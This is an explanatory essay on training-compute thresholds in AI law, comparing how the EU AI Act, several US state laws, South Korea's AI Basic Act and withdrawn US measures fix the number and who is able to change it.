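# Fixed Compute Thresholds and Other Early Technical Criteria in AI Law

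## What a training-compute threshold is and why lawmakers used one

A training-compute threshold is a set number of computing operations above which the law places extra duties on the company that trained an AI model. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act, which EU negotiators agreed on in December 2023. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold for reporting to the government at 10^26 operations.

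The two numbers appeared within weeks of each other, when researchers did not agree on how closely training compute relates to danger. Critics think lawmakers wrote a technical guess into law that was bound to become outdated. Defenders think a rough way to regulate the most powerful models in 2023 was better than a precise one years later. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what the number measures.

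### Training, FLOP and the size of 10^25

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as an iterative process in which the parameters adapt to a large amount of data. A language model is trained mostly to predict text. The training program feeds it a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the program slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this with text from a large part of the public internet.

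The nudging consists of multiplications and additions on floating-point numbers, which are a computer's version of scientific notation. One such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Training compute is the total number of FLOP over the whole training process, so it measures an amount of work, like kilometers driven. Chip makers advertise a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and some early commentary on the Act confused the two.

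Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common data-center chip of the early 2020s rated at 312 trillion operations per second, can perform 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) would take about 53,000 of these chips a week, or about 1,000 of them a year. Real training runs need more chips or more time, since chips rarely work at their rated speed.

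### Why more compute has tended to give more capable models

Researchers measure how well training is going by a quantity called loss, which is high when the model's predictions are bad and low when they are good. Around 2020 several groups found that loss falls in a strikingly regular way as training compute rises. These regularities are the scaling laws, and a common form is

L(C) ≈ L₀ + a · C^(−b)

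where C is training compute, L is the loss, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to data. The important feature is the exponent. Every tenfold increase in C shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion. If b were 0.05, say, each factor of ten would remove about 11 percent of what remained. Progress is therefore predictable but expensive, and a developer who wants steady improvement has to keep multiplying the compute. Developers did: according to Heim and Koessler, the compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduce a chart by the research group Epoch AI of 231 language models, in which the larger runs clearly reach lower loss.

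The formula predicts only loss, while lawmakers care about harm. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, and better performance tends to go with greater potential for harm, because a more capable model is more useful to criminals and more people come to rely on it. Compute is therefore an easily measured proxy for risk, connected to it by three loose links: compute to loss, loss to performance, and performance to harm. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until they became larger still. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, partly because the tests are all-or-nothing. How much harm a capability does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. If each link were a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between the two would be only about 0.5. Those numbers are invented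 for illustration, but Heim and Koessler, who favor thresholds, call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

A scaling law also holds only for a given way of training. When somebody finds a better architecture or better data, the constants change, and the same C gives a lower loss. This causes most of the later problems with compute thresholds.

### What made the number attractive

It is hard to identify the riskiest models before they reach the public because good evidence of risk comes late. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack requires a finished model, and counting its users requires a released one. Developers can estimate training compute from their plans before the model exists.

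Developers can estimate training compute from the model's design and the amount of training data, and they have good reason to, since a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers for companies, relies on this point. It explains that providers know before training ends whether they will exceed the threshold because they allocate computing resources up front.

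Compute also tracks capability in a way that is hard to fake, because a company using a given method cannot cut compute without losing capability. Test scores are easier to manipulate, since a company can tune a model to do better or worse on a particular test without changing much else about it.

Another attraction of compute is that outsiders can check it. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or the model's design, which is far less intrusive than inspecting the model. This advantage was smaller in practice. Erben and colleagues doubt that regulators can verify compute comprehensively without new legal powers or international agreements, and they note that the AI Act leaves unclear whether the EU may demand a cloud company's records.

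Finally, compute tracks cost, which mattered a great deal politically because European governments worried about burdening their own start-ups. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a 10^25 run at about $7 million, assuming an optimistic hourly price and excluding salaries and earlier experiments. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from the nonprofit The Future Society, estimates €234 million because it assumes that the developer buys the chips and surrounding hardware, and it includes a year of staff costs. Most university groups and small firms could not afford either sum. The Future Society also calculated that the strictest rules then under consideration would add 0.42 percent to that €234 million. It was campaigning for stricter rules at the time, but compliance would be a serious part of the total cost only if the estimate were too low by a factor of ten or more.

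Heim and Koessler sensibly conclude that training compute, a crude measure that is cheap and available early, is suited to a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. They argue that costly requirements on companies should be based on tests of the model itself.

### How 10^25 entered EU law

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI and had no tier for models. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) gives the example of software that screens job applicants, which faced strict duties, and a spam filter, which did not. Firms that supplied a model for somebody else's product only had to cooperate with the product's maker, because the drafters had narrow, single-task models in mind.

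Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that warned of the gap during a consultation in August 2021. Member states negotiate in the Council of the EU, whose presidency rotates every six months. Accounts differ on what the Slovenian presidency did in November 2021. Uuk says it was the first to suggest treating general-purpose AI separately, while *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legislative history from the weeks after the final deal, says it explicitly excluded such systems. The French presidency added provisions on them in 2022. On 6 December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the Council adopted its common position. According to its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), some of the requirements for high-risk uses would also apply to general-purpose systems, and a later measure would set the details. Parliament's position of June 2023 went further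 and put duties on the developers of all foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models. Neither position relied on a compute figure.

The Council, Parliament and Commission added the compute threshold in the last months, while they were negotiating a joint text. A July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues had already given 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple cutoff for potentially dangerous models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that after the negotiating session of 24 October 2023, a tiered system looked likely, with heavier duties only for the most powerful models, and that Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules. But France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" instead. In a position paper, Google (2023) asked negotiators to first work out which metrics connect risk with a model's output and performance.

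A week before the deal, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models proposed a more developed alternative (Stanford CRFM, 2023). The statute would define the upper tier by demonstrated impact on society without naming a number. The new AI Office, the Commission body that would enforce the rules, would set the level and have the power to change it quickly. The center suggested measures such as the number of paying customers or of applications built on a model, but conceded that too little was public about the use of these models to say what level would make sense. This lack of data probably explains much of why lawmakers chose compute. Impact was closer to what they cared about, but nobody could measure it in December 2023, whereas outsiders could at least estimate compute.

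The Future Society recorded figures from 10^21 to 10^26 in the debate over the threshold, a hundred-thousandfold range. Five A100 chips running for a little over a week would have been enough to cross the lowest. By The Future Society's count, no model would have crossed the highest, eight models fell between 10^24 and 10^25, and two were above 10^25. One of those two was OpenAI's GPT-4, with an estimated 2.1×10^25; the other, from the start-up Inflection, was unconfirmed. The deal of 8 December set the threshold at 10^25.

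The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a set of questions and answers published days after the deal, explains that the 10^25 threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. It argues that extra duties for their makers were reasonable because nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. Negotiators therefore set the threshold just below the leading models rather than basing it on a measurement of danger.

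Lawmakers also knew the threshold was provisional. *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, which the Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and 10^25 as an "initial threshold" to be adjusted later. The Commission can adjust it through a delegated act, without a new law.

### Two opposite ways to go out of date

People often say that the threshold is "outdated" as if that were one complaint. It is two, and they pull in opposite directions.

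More efficient training lets capable models fall below the threshold. Suppose a better training method doubles what each FLOP achieves. A developer can then match an older 10^25 FLOP model with 5×10^24, and the new model falls outside the presumption even though it is just as capable. The threshold is then under-inclusive, meaning it misses models that warrant the duties. This criticism was possible from the start. Two days after the deal, the law professor Hacker (2023) objected in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* that 10^25 left out GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which were all on the market and, in Hacker's view, already a systemic risk. Hacker wanted a threshold of 10^24.

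As training compute grows, a fixed threshold starts to cover ordinary models. If compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it increases tenfold in about twenty months, so a threshold set just below the largest runs of 2023 is soon far below the largest new ones. Chips also get cheaper, which allows smaller companies to train models above the threshold. The result is over-inclusion, meaning that the law covers models that do not warrant its duties. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 because the existing one would cover too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

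Within two years, some informed people wanted to lower the threshold tenfold and others wanted to raise it tenfold, because they wanted it to do different things. Hacker wanted to identify models capable enough to do damage, and for that purpose better efficiency is a reason to keep lowering the threshold. Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to spend limited staff on the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day, so the threshold would have to rise as those models used more compute. The Act gives some support to both approaches. Recital 111 defines the target as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which favors raising the number, but the first reason it gives for adjustment is algorithmic improvement, which favors lowering it. A fixed figure can serve either aim for a while, and nobody had to choose between them in December 2023, when GPT-4 was near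 the top on both counts.

### What would count as evidence

The threshold's age alone proves little. If the Commission can update it in time, or can cover the models it misses in some other way, an outdated threshold is just an inconvenience.

Serious evidence that the threshold had done harm would be a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations that caused large-scale damage, or showed in tests that it could, while the authorities had no information about it because they were watching the compute figure. Less dramatic harms would include spending money and expert time on models nobody thinks dangerous, or developers redesigning their training to stay under the line. It would also count against the early drafters if having a number in the statute made it harder to adopt a better test once one was available.

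Evidence that the law has helped would be cases where officials got information only because of the law and then used it, such as learning of an incident in time or getting a company to delay or change a release. A safety evaluation in a regulator's files is not enough, because the company may have run it anyway. The Future Society pointed out in 2023 that several of the proposed duties matched what leading companies already did. Uuk dates the real test to 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand information, order changes and impose fines. Direct evidence from the AI Act therefore covers only a few months, so some of the evidence has to come from measurements of the models themselves and from older laws that fixed a technical number early.

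## What the laws fix and who can change it

Two hypothetical models show how much discretion a law leaves officials once its compute threshold is out of date. The first is small but dangerous, because an efficient training method let it match the best models on the market with only 8×10^24 FLOP. The second is large but unremarkable, the product of a wasteful training run that used 2×10^26 FLOP. A sensible regulator would want the law to cover the first model and not the second. The legal texts determine whether that is possible and how many people must agree first, and they differ more than their similar thresholds suggest.

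### Definitions and presumptions

Most of these laws use compute to define what they cover. California's statute on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Below that figure a model is not a "frontier model", however dangerous it turns out to be, and above it a model is one, however harmless. If C is a model's training compute and T is the number in the statute, the rule is

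covered if and only if C > T

The EU AI Act uses its number differently. Its target is a property of the model, "high impact capabilities". Call that property H. The number only settles what officials assume about H to begin with:

covered if H; and if C > T, assume H until the provider shows otherwise

This is a rebuttable presumption. Courts in many countries, for example, presume that someone missing for seven years is dead. The legal question is still whether the person is dead, and proof that they are alive defeats the presumption.

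The difference between a definition and a presumption matters once T is out of date. Under a definition, the law then misclassifies models, and the only remedy is to change T. Under a presumption, an outdated T puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. The authority must show that the small model is dangerous, and the developer of the large one must show that it is not. That is slower and more expensive than having the right number, but both models can still be classified correctly.

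One drawback of a presumption is that a company below the line cannot be sure it is outside the law. Another is that the authority needs people who can judge capability, and a large part of the reason for using a number was to need fewer such people.

### How a model gets in and out under the EU Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it meets either of two conditions, neither of which depends on compute. The first is that the model has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators judge with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The second is that the Commission decides the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. Compute appears only in the next paragraph of the article, under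 which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

When the Commission designates a model in this way, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include training compute, the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and the number of users. The annex also sets a fixed threshold. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission can amend this list too.

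The Commission can therefore designate a small, dangerous model even if it is far below the 10^25 threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) criticizes the EU regime as "silent" on inference, the computing a model does when people use it. The numerical threshold does leave out inference, but a model that became dangerous through long reasoning or access to tools could still qualify for designation, because the annex covers autonomy and tools.

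The harder problem is finding out about the small model in time. On paper, its developer must notify the Commission, because Article 52 of the EU AI Act ties that duty to the capability test, which also applies below 10^25. But Article 51 names no particular benchmark or passing score, so a company that would rather not know can easily conclude that its model falls short. In practice, the Commission would probably have to notice the model on its own, most likely after release. The compute threshold was attractive because it could identify models earlier.

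The provider of a large model with unremarkable capabilities must still notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has booked the chips for a training run above 10^25 floating-point operations therefore cannot wait until training ends. With the notification, the provider may submit arguments that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The burden is on the provider, and if its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the systemic-risk category. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

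The wording gives providers a narrower way out than the word "presumption" suggests. The law presumes that a model above the compute threshold has high-impact capabilities, but Article 52 explicitly provides only for a model that has them and yet, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Read together, the two articles probably also allow a provider to argue that its model lacks those capabilities, which would be easier to win.

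If the Commission has designated a model, its provider can request reassessment after six months, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons", and again six months after each refusal. Article 52 contains no such right for a model classified through the presumption. A model that was near the top in 2024 and ordinary by 2027 would therefore have no express way out unless the threshold rose, even though this is the most predictable kind of error with a fixed threshold.

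### How the Commission can move the number

Article 51 also requires the Commission to keep the threshold current. The Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the figure "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of what might make a change necessary. The first would be a reason to lower the threshold, and the second a reason to raise it.

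The Commission consults experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. Under Article 97, it then notifies Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The act enters into force if neither objects, or sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object. Either can block the act but cannot amend it. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block it, and the Council needs a qualified majority.

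A new threshold therefore needs no vote in its favor and takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either of them can also withdraw the power to set new thresholds at any time. Otherwise the power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the extension.

The Commission's duty to update the threshold is weaker than "shall" implies, because the Commission judges when a change is necessary. Sweden sued the Commission for failing to adopt a delegated act on hormone-disrupting chemicals, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the failure was unlawful. But the chemicals law had set a deadline of December 2013 for that act. Article 51 sets no deadline, so a government that thought the 10^25 threshold badly outdated would first have to persuade judges that a change was necessary.

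The Commission can clearly raise or lower the figure, and its power to "supplement benchmarks and indicators" would let it add a second test next to compute. It is more doubtful that the Commission could replace compute entirely with another measure, because the treaties reserve the essential elements of a law to Parliament and the Council. A company that disliked the new measure could argue in court that the Commission had exceeded its powers.

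The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, makes 43 numbered changes to the AI Act, but none amends Article 51, Article 52 or Annex XIII. One change restates the central paragraphs of Article 97, solely to add two delegated powers to the list. The power over the threshold keeps its original start date and three-month objection period.

The regulation did change other provisions that had proved impractical, postponing the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. In the recitals, the European Union attributed a burden "heavier than expected" to late technical standards and slow national preparations. It is unclear why the regulation did not address the 10^25 threshold. Legislators may have thought the figure good enough, or may have been content to leave it to the Commission, which can change it under its delegated power. The episode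 does show that the slower route of amending the law can take less than a year. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026. Even without the delegated power, a threshold that everybody agreed was wrong would not have to stay in place for years.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws are more rigid. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a specialized biology model would probably fall outside the law no matter how much compute was used to train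 it.

A second threshold, the developer's revenue, determines how much it has to do. Any "frontier developer" must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state summaries of its risk assessments. If a start-up trained the large, dull model, it would face only the lighter duties. It could not escape them by proving the model harmless, because the statute has no procedure for that.

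The law's requirements do not cover small models, even dangerous ones. In the statute's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". For now, the statute only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models.

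No one in California's executive branch can change the 10^26 threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions still fit the technology and send its recommendations to the Legislature. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until 1 June 2026. The Legislature can then decide whether to pass a bill. An ordinary California bill takes effect in the January after it passes, so any change recommended in the first report would normally take effect in January 2028 at the earliest.

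The statute also lists what the department must take into account, and the list favors the current compute-based approach. Recommendations should aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. Those are the main advantages of compute over any test of the finished model. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. Only the general instruction to reflect scientific and technological developments covers how well the compute threshold still identifies dangerous models.

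According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, so that the law would keep pace with the technology. In its analysis of the final text, the Assembly reported only that the Department of Technology may offer the Legislature guidance on redefining who falls under the law.

The change went against expert advice that the state had requested. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary tools" and that policymakers need ways to adapt them, including by replacing the metric as well as the value. The statute's findings praise the working group behind that report, but the only part of its advice that remains in the law is a yearly review, without any power to act on it.

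New York's RAISE Act took a more complicated route to nearly the same result. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a requirement that the model's computing cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

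The original text also covered some models below the compute threshold if they were made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, such a model had to have capabilities similar or equivalent to those of a frontier model and more than $5 million in computing costs. If the developer of the small, dangerous model had used distillation, the original law would probably have applied.

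The bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) introduced in January removed the RAISE Act's clause on distillation and defines a frontier model in the same words as California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the bill also replaced the old test for a large developer, which depended on spending on compute, with California's test of $500 million in revenue. Matching California made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but it also removed the only provision in any of the three state laws that could have covered a model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

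New York's new AI office, in the Department of Financial Services, can write rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and can consider additional reporting requirements. It probably can't use these powers to change the threshold, because the legislature wrote the number into the definition and gave the office no express power over it. From 2028 the office will publish a yearly report with "recommended updates to this article, if any".

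Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many of its duties starting in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million threshold as the other two laws. Its duties go further than theirs because large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Its only provision for updating the compute threshold is a yearly report from the state's emergency management agency, starting in 2029, which may recommend changes to the Act.

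Each of the three definitions is harder to change because it matches the others. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations and the other two states did not, a company whose largest model fell between the old and new thresholds would be a frontier developer in New York and Illinois but not in California. Companies would lobby against such a split, and legislators who had just spent months aligning the laws would be reluctant to cause one, so the three states will probably change their definitions together or leave them as they are.

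### South Korea's number in a decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, and it has applied since 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers to assess and reduce risks over the life of an AI system, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents, if the system's cumulative training compute reaches the threshold. The decree set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

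Korea's president can amend the decree after discussion in the cabinet, without a vote in the Assembly. No other institution has a period in which to block an amendment, so the Korean threshold is easier to change than any other now in force.

Besides setting the compute threshold, the decree also requires that a system use the most advanced AI technology and that its risks have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A large but unremarkable model would meet neither condition. These conditions can only narrow the category, so a small, dangerous model stays outside it until the government lowers the compute threshold.

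Korea and the EU have separate rules for risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, that apply regardless of compute. A company that used the small model for hiring would have duties in both places. But those duties concern fairness and reliability in hiring, and would do little to stop a model from helping people write malicious software.

### American numbers that did not last

Three other American instruments used 10^26, and each let an official or agency change the threshold. Governor Newsom vetoed one, and the Trump administration withdrew the other two.

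President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs and safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold was lower because of concern that even a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen. The order instructed the Commerce Department to define its own technical conditions and update them regularly, and both thresholds applied only until it defined them. President Trump revoked the order before the department had completed a permanent reporting rule.

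California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have imposed much heavier duties than SB 53, including safety protocols and the ability to shut a model down completely. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and expensive fine-tuned versions of them. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have had the state's Government Operations Agency update the compute figure by regulation every year from 2027.

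Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a threshold covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then convened the expert group whose report recommended adaptable thresholds (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025).

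A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also excludes smaller models and, unlike the bill he had vetoed, does not let any agency change the threshold. Its duties are lighter, mostly requiring companies to publish documents. Missing a dangerous small model is easier to accept in such a law because it is not meant to keep people safe by itself. But Newsom's objection to the earlier bill's threshold applies equally to SB 53.

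The AI Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, was a system of export controls. Among other things, it required a license to export the weights (trained parameters) of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download, as well as closed models less powerful than the best downloadable one. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, without anyone amending the rule. This was never tested, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

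The table compares the eight instruments. Its last two columns show how each would apply to the small, dangerous model and the large, dull one.

| Law or order | Number (FLOP) | Second condition | Who can change the number | Route in for a model below it | Way out for a model above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | None | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Capability test or Commission designation | Provider argues that the model poses no systemic risk |
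| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Legislature, on yearly advice | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Legislature, on yearly advice | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Legislature, on yearly advice | None | None |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 | Most advanced technology; broad and serious risk | President and cabinet, by decree | None | System fails one of the decree's other conditions |
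| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | State agency, every year from 2027 | None | None |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | None | Commerce Department | None | None |
| US AI Diffusion rule (withdrawn 2025) | 10^26 | Weights not public | Commerce Department | None | Developer publishes the weights, or a better open model exists |

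Only the EU can cover the small model without changing the compute threshold. That makes the Act less dependent on the 10^25 figure than its critics often suppose, but more dependent on the Commission's ability to spot such a model and prove its case. Under the American state laws, the only remedy for either model is a new statute.

The American record gives some reason for caution about letting an agency change the threshold. A president can undo an executive order with a signature, and a department can withdraw its own rule almost as easily, so the federal instruments whose thresholds were easiest to update were also the easiest to abolish. This is only weak evidence, because the Trump administration objected to the policies as a whole and would have ended them whatever the threshold was. Still, California's law is hard to amend, which could leave its 10^26 threshold outdated but also protects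 its reporting duties from a change of governor. The Korean and EU laws avoid most of this trade-off by putting the duties in a statute and letting the executive adjust the threshold.

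## Arguments for legislating early and for waiting

The first value set for a threshold is a guess, even if officials can easily adjust it later. Legislating early creates a legal basis for oversight sooner, but waiting may let lawmakers find a better number or a better thing to measure. Scholars debated this choice long before large language models existed.

### Precise rules and open standards

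Lawyers call a speed limit of 90 kilometers an hour a rule and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the law professor Kaplow (1992) traced the difference to timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while courts or officials decide what a standard requires afterward.

Which is cheaper depends largely on how many cases there will be. Suppose that working out a good rule costs F, once, and that applying it costs a per case. A standard costs nothing to work out in advance but costs a larger amount, A, per case, because companies pay lawyers to predict the decision and officials investigate each time. Over n cases the rule is cheaper if

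n > F / (A − a)

Millions of people drive every day, so working out a speed limit is worth the effort. Surgical errors are rarer and more varied, so courts decide in each case whether the surgeon took reasonable care.

The EU AI Act contains both a rule, the 10^25 threshold, and a standard, "high-impact capabilities". On cost alone, a rule would have been hard to justify in December 2023, when The Future Society counted only two models above the threshold. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) make a similar point in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*. They argue that EU merger law still needs fixed thresholds because the Commission deals with companies from the whole economy, but they expect so few companies to make systemic-risk models that the AI Office can judge each case properly. They may be too optimistic, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that any fixed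 threshold will cover more models every year.

The better argument for the rule is that it applies before anyone is harmed. Someone hurt by a careless driver can sue, and other drivers learn from the court's decision what counts as careless. That works badly if the first case involves a model that helped somebody make a pathogen. Some precautions also have to start before the model exists. For example, a company needs to know when it plans a training run that it must protect the model's weights from theft.

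This way of counting costs also assumes that lawmakers can find out what the rule should be if they pay for enough research. In 2023 they could not have learned this however much they spent, because nobody knew. A precise number still saved companies from guessing how officials would decide, but it did so by writing the lawmakers' own guess into the rule.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act's detailed rules make it hard for regulators to adapt, while its vague ones leave companies unable to plan. Carey describes the compute threshold as "permanently anchored in the past", because lawmakers derived it from earlier models, and as empty, because it does not identify the harms the law is supposed to prevent. The first criticism is fair, but it applies to any fixed number and matters only if officials are slow to change it. The second is unconvincing, because the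 threshold mainly determines who must report to the Commission.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can cheaply change how it develops but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city in 1900 could easily have planned its streets around something other than cars, but hardly anyone foresaw what heavy traffic would do to it.

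People often cite the Collingridge dilemma as a reason to regulate early, but it is an equally good reason to expect early regulation to be badly aimed. Collingridge's advice was to stop relying on forecasts and prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. By that standard, the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 was a better decision than California's 10^26, even though California chose its threshold two years later and with more evidence. The Commission can correct its figure by delegated act, while California needs a new statute.

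Laws can also become hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues argue from the early history of the internet that the first choices of engineers and policymakers constrain later ones for a long time. They mainly use this to argue for considering safety early, but it also applies to thresholds, which are themselves early choices. Three state statutes now contain the 10^26 threshold, even though President Trump revoked the executive order that introduced it.

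The reliance on scaling is a separate reason for having legislated when lawmakers did. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), ever-larger training runs made AI development unusually easy to follow, because officials could track the resources and roughly predict the results. If other methods gradually weaken the link between training compute and capability, a compute threshold is most useful in its first years. Lawmakers who waited until researchers fully understood the link might have adopted a threshold just as it was becoming less useful.

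Governments that wait for better science before legislating may still intervene in AI companies' work. In August 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants legislation, so it has an interest in making the alternative look bad. But the complaint illustrates how officials who are worried about a model may act without a published criterion if the law does not provide one.

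### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds by arguing that the burden of a duty should match the quality of the evidence behind it, so a crude measure such as compute should trigger only duties that are light or easy to reverse. Under their scheme, a company whose model exceeds the threshold notifies the government and tests the model, and the test results determine what else it must do. Compute may also trigger a few precautions, such as protecting the weights during training, if the company can end these precautions once the model proves harmless.

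Other laws already use thresholds to trigger closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency does a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. Heim and Koessler want most AI law to ignore compute, because bias in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

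On this view, mistakes do little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a duty to register large models with the government. If the threshold is too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork, which is a small burden compared with the benefit of knowing who is building what. The paper recommends much more care with rules that stop companies from releasing models, including cost-benefit analysis and criteria that officials can adapt.

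The best-known case against fixed numerical thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by the computer scientist Hooker, who then headed a research lab at Cohere, an AI developer with a commercial interest in how governments regulated models. Hooker argues that fixed cutoffs work when the thing measured is stable. Doctors give extra care to babies below a certain birth weight, for example, and babies will weigh about the same in ten years. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers, adds that the measure must also have a clear, well-evidenced link to the harm, as the distance between aircraft and obstacles near an airport does.

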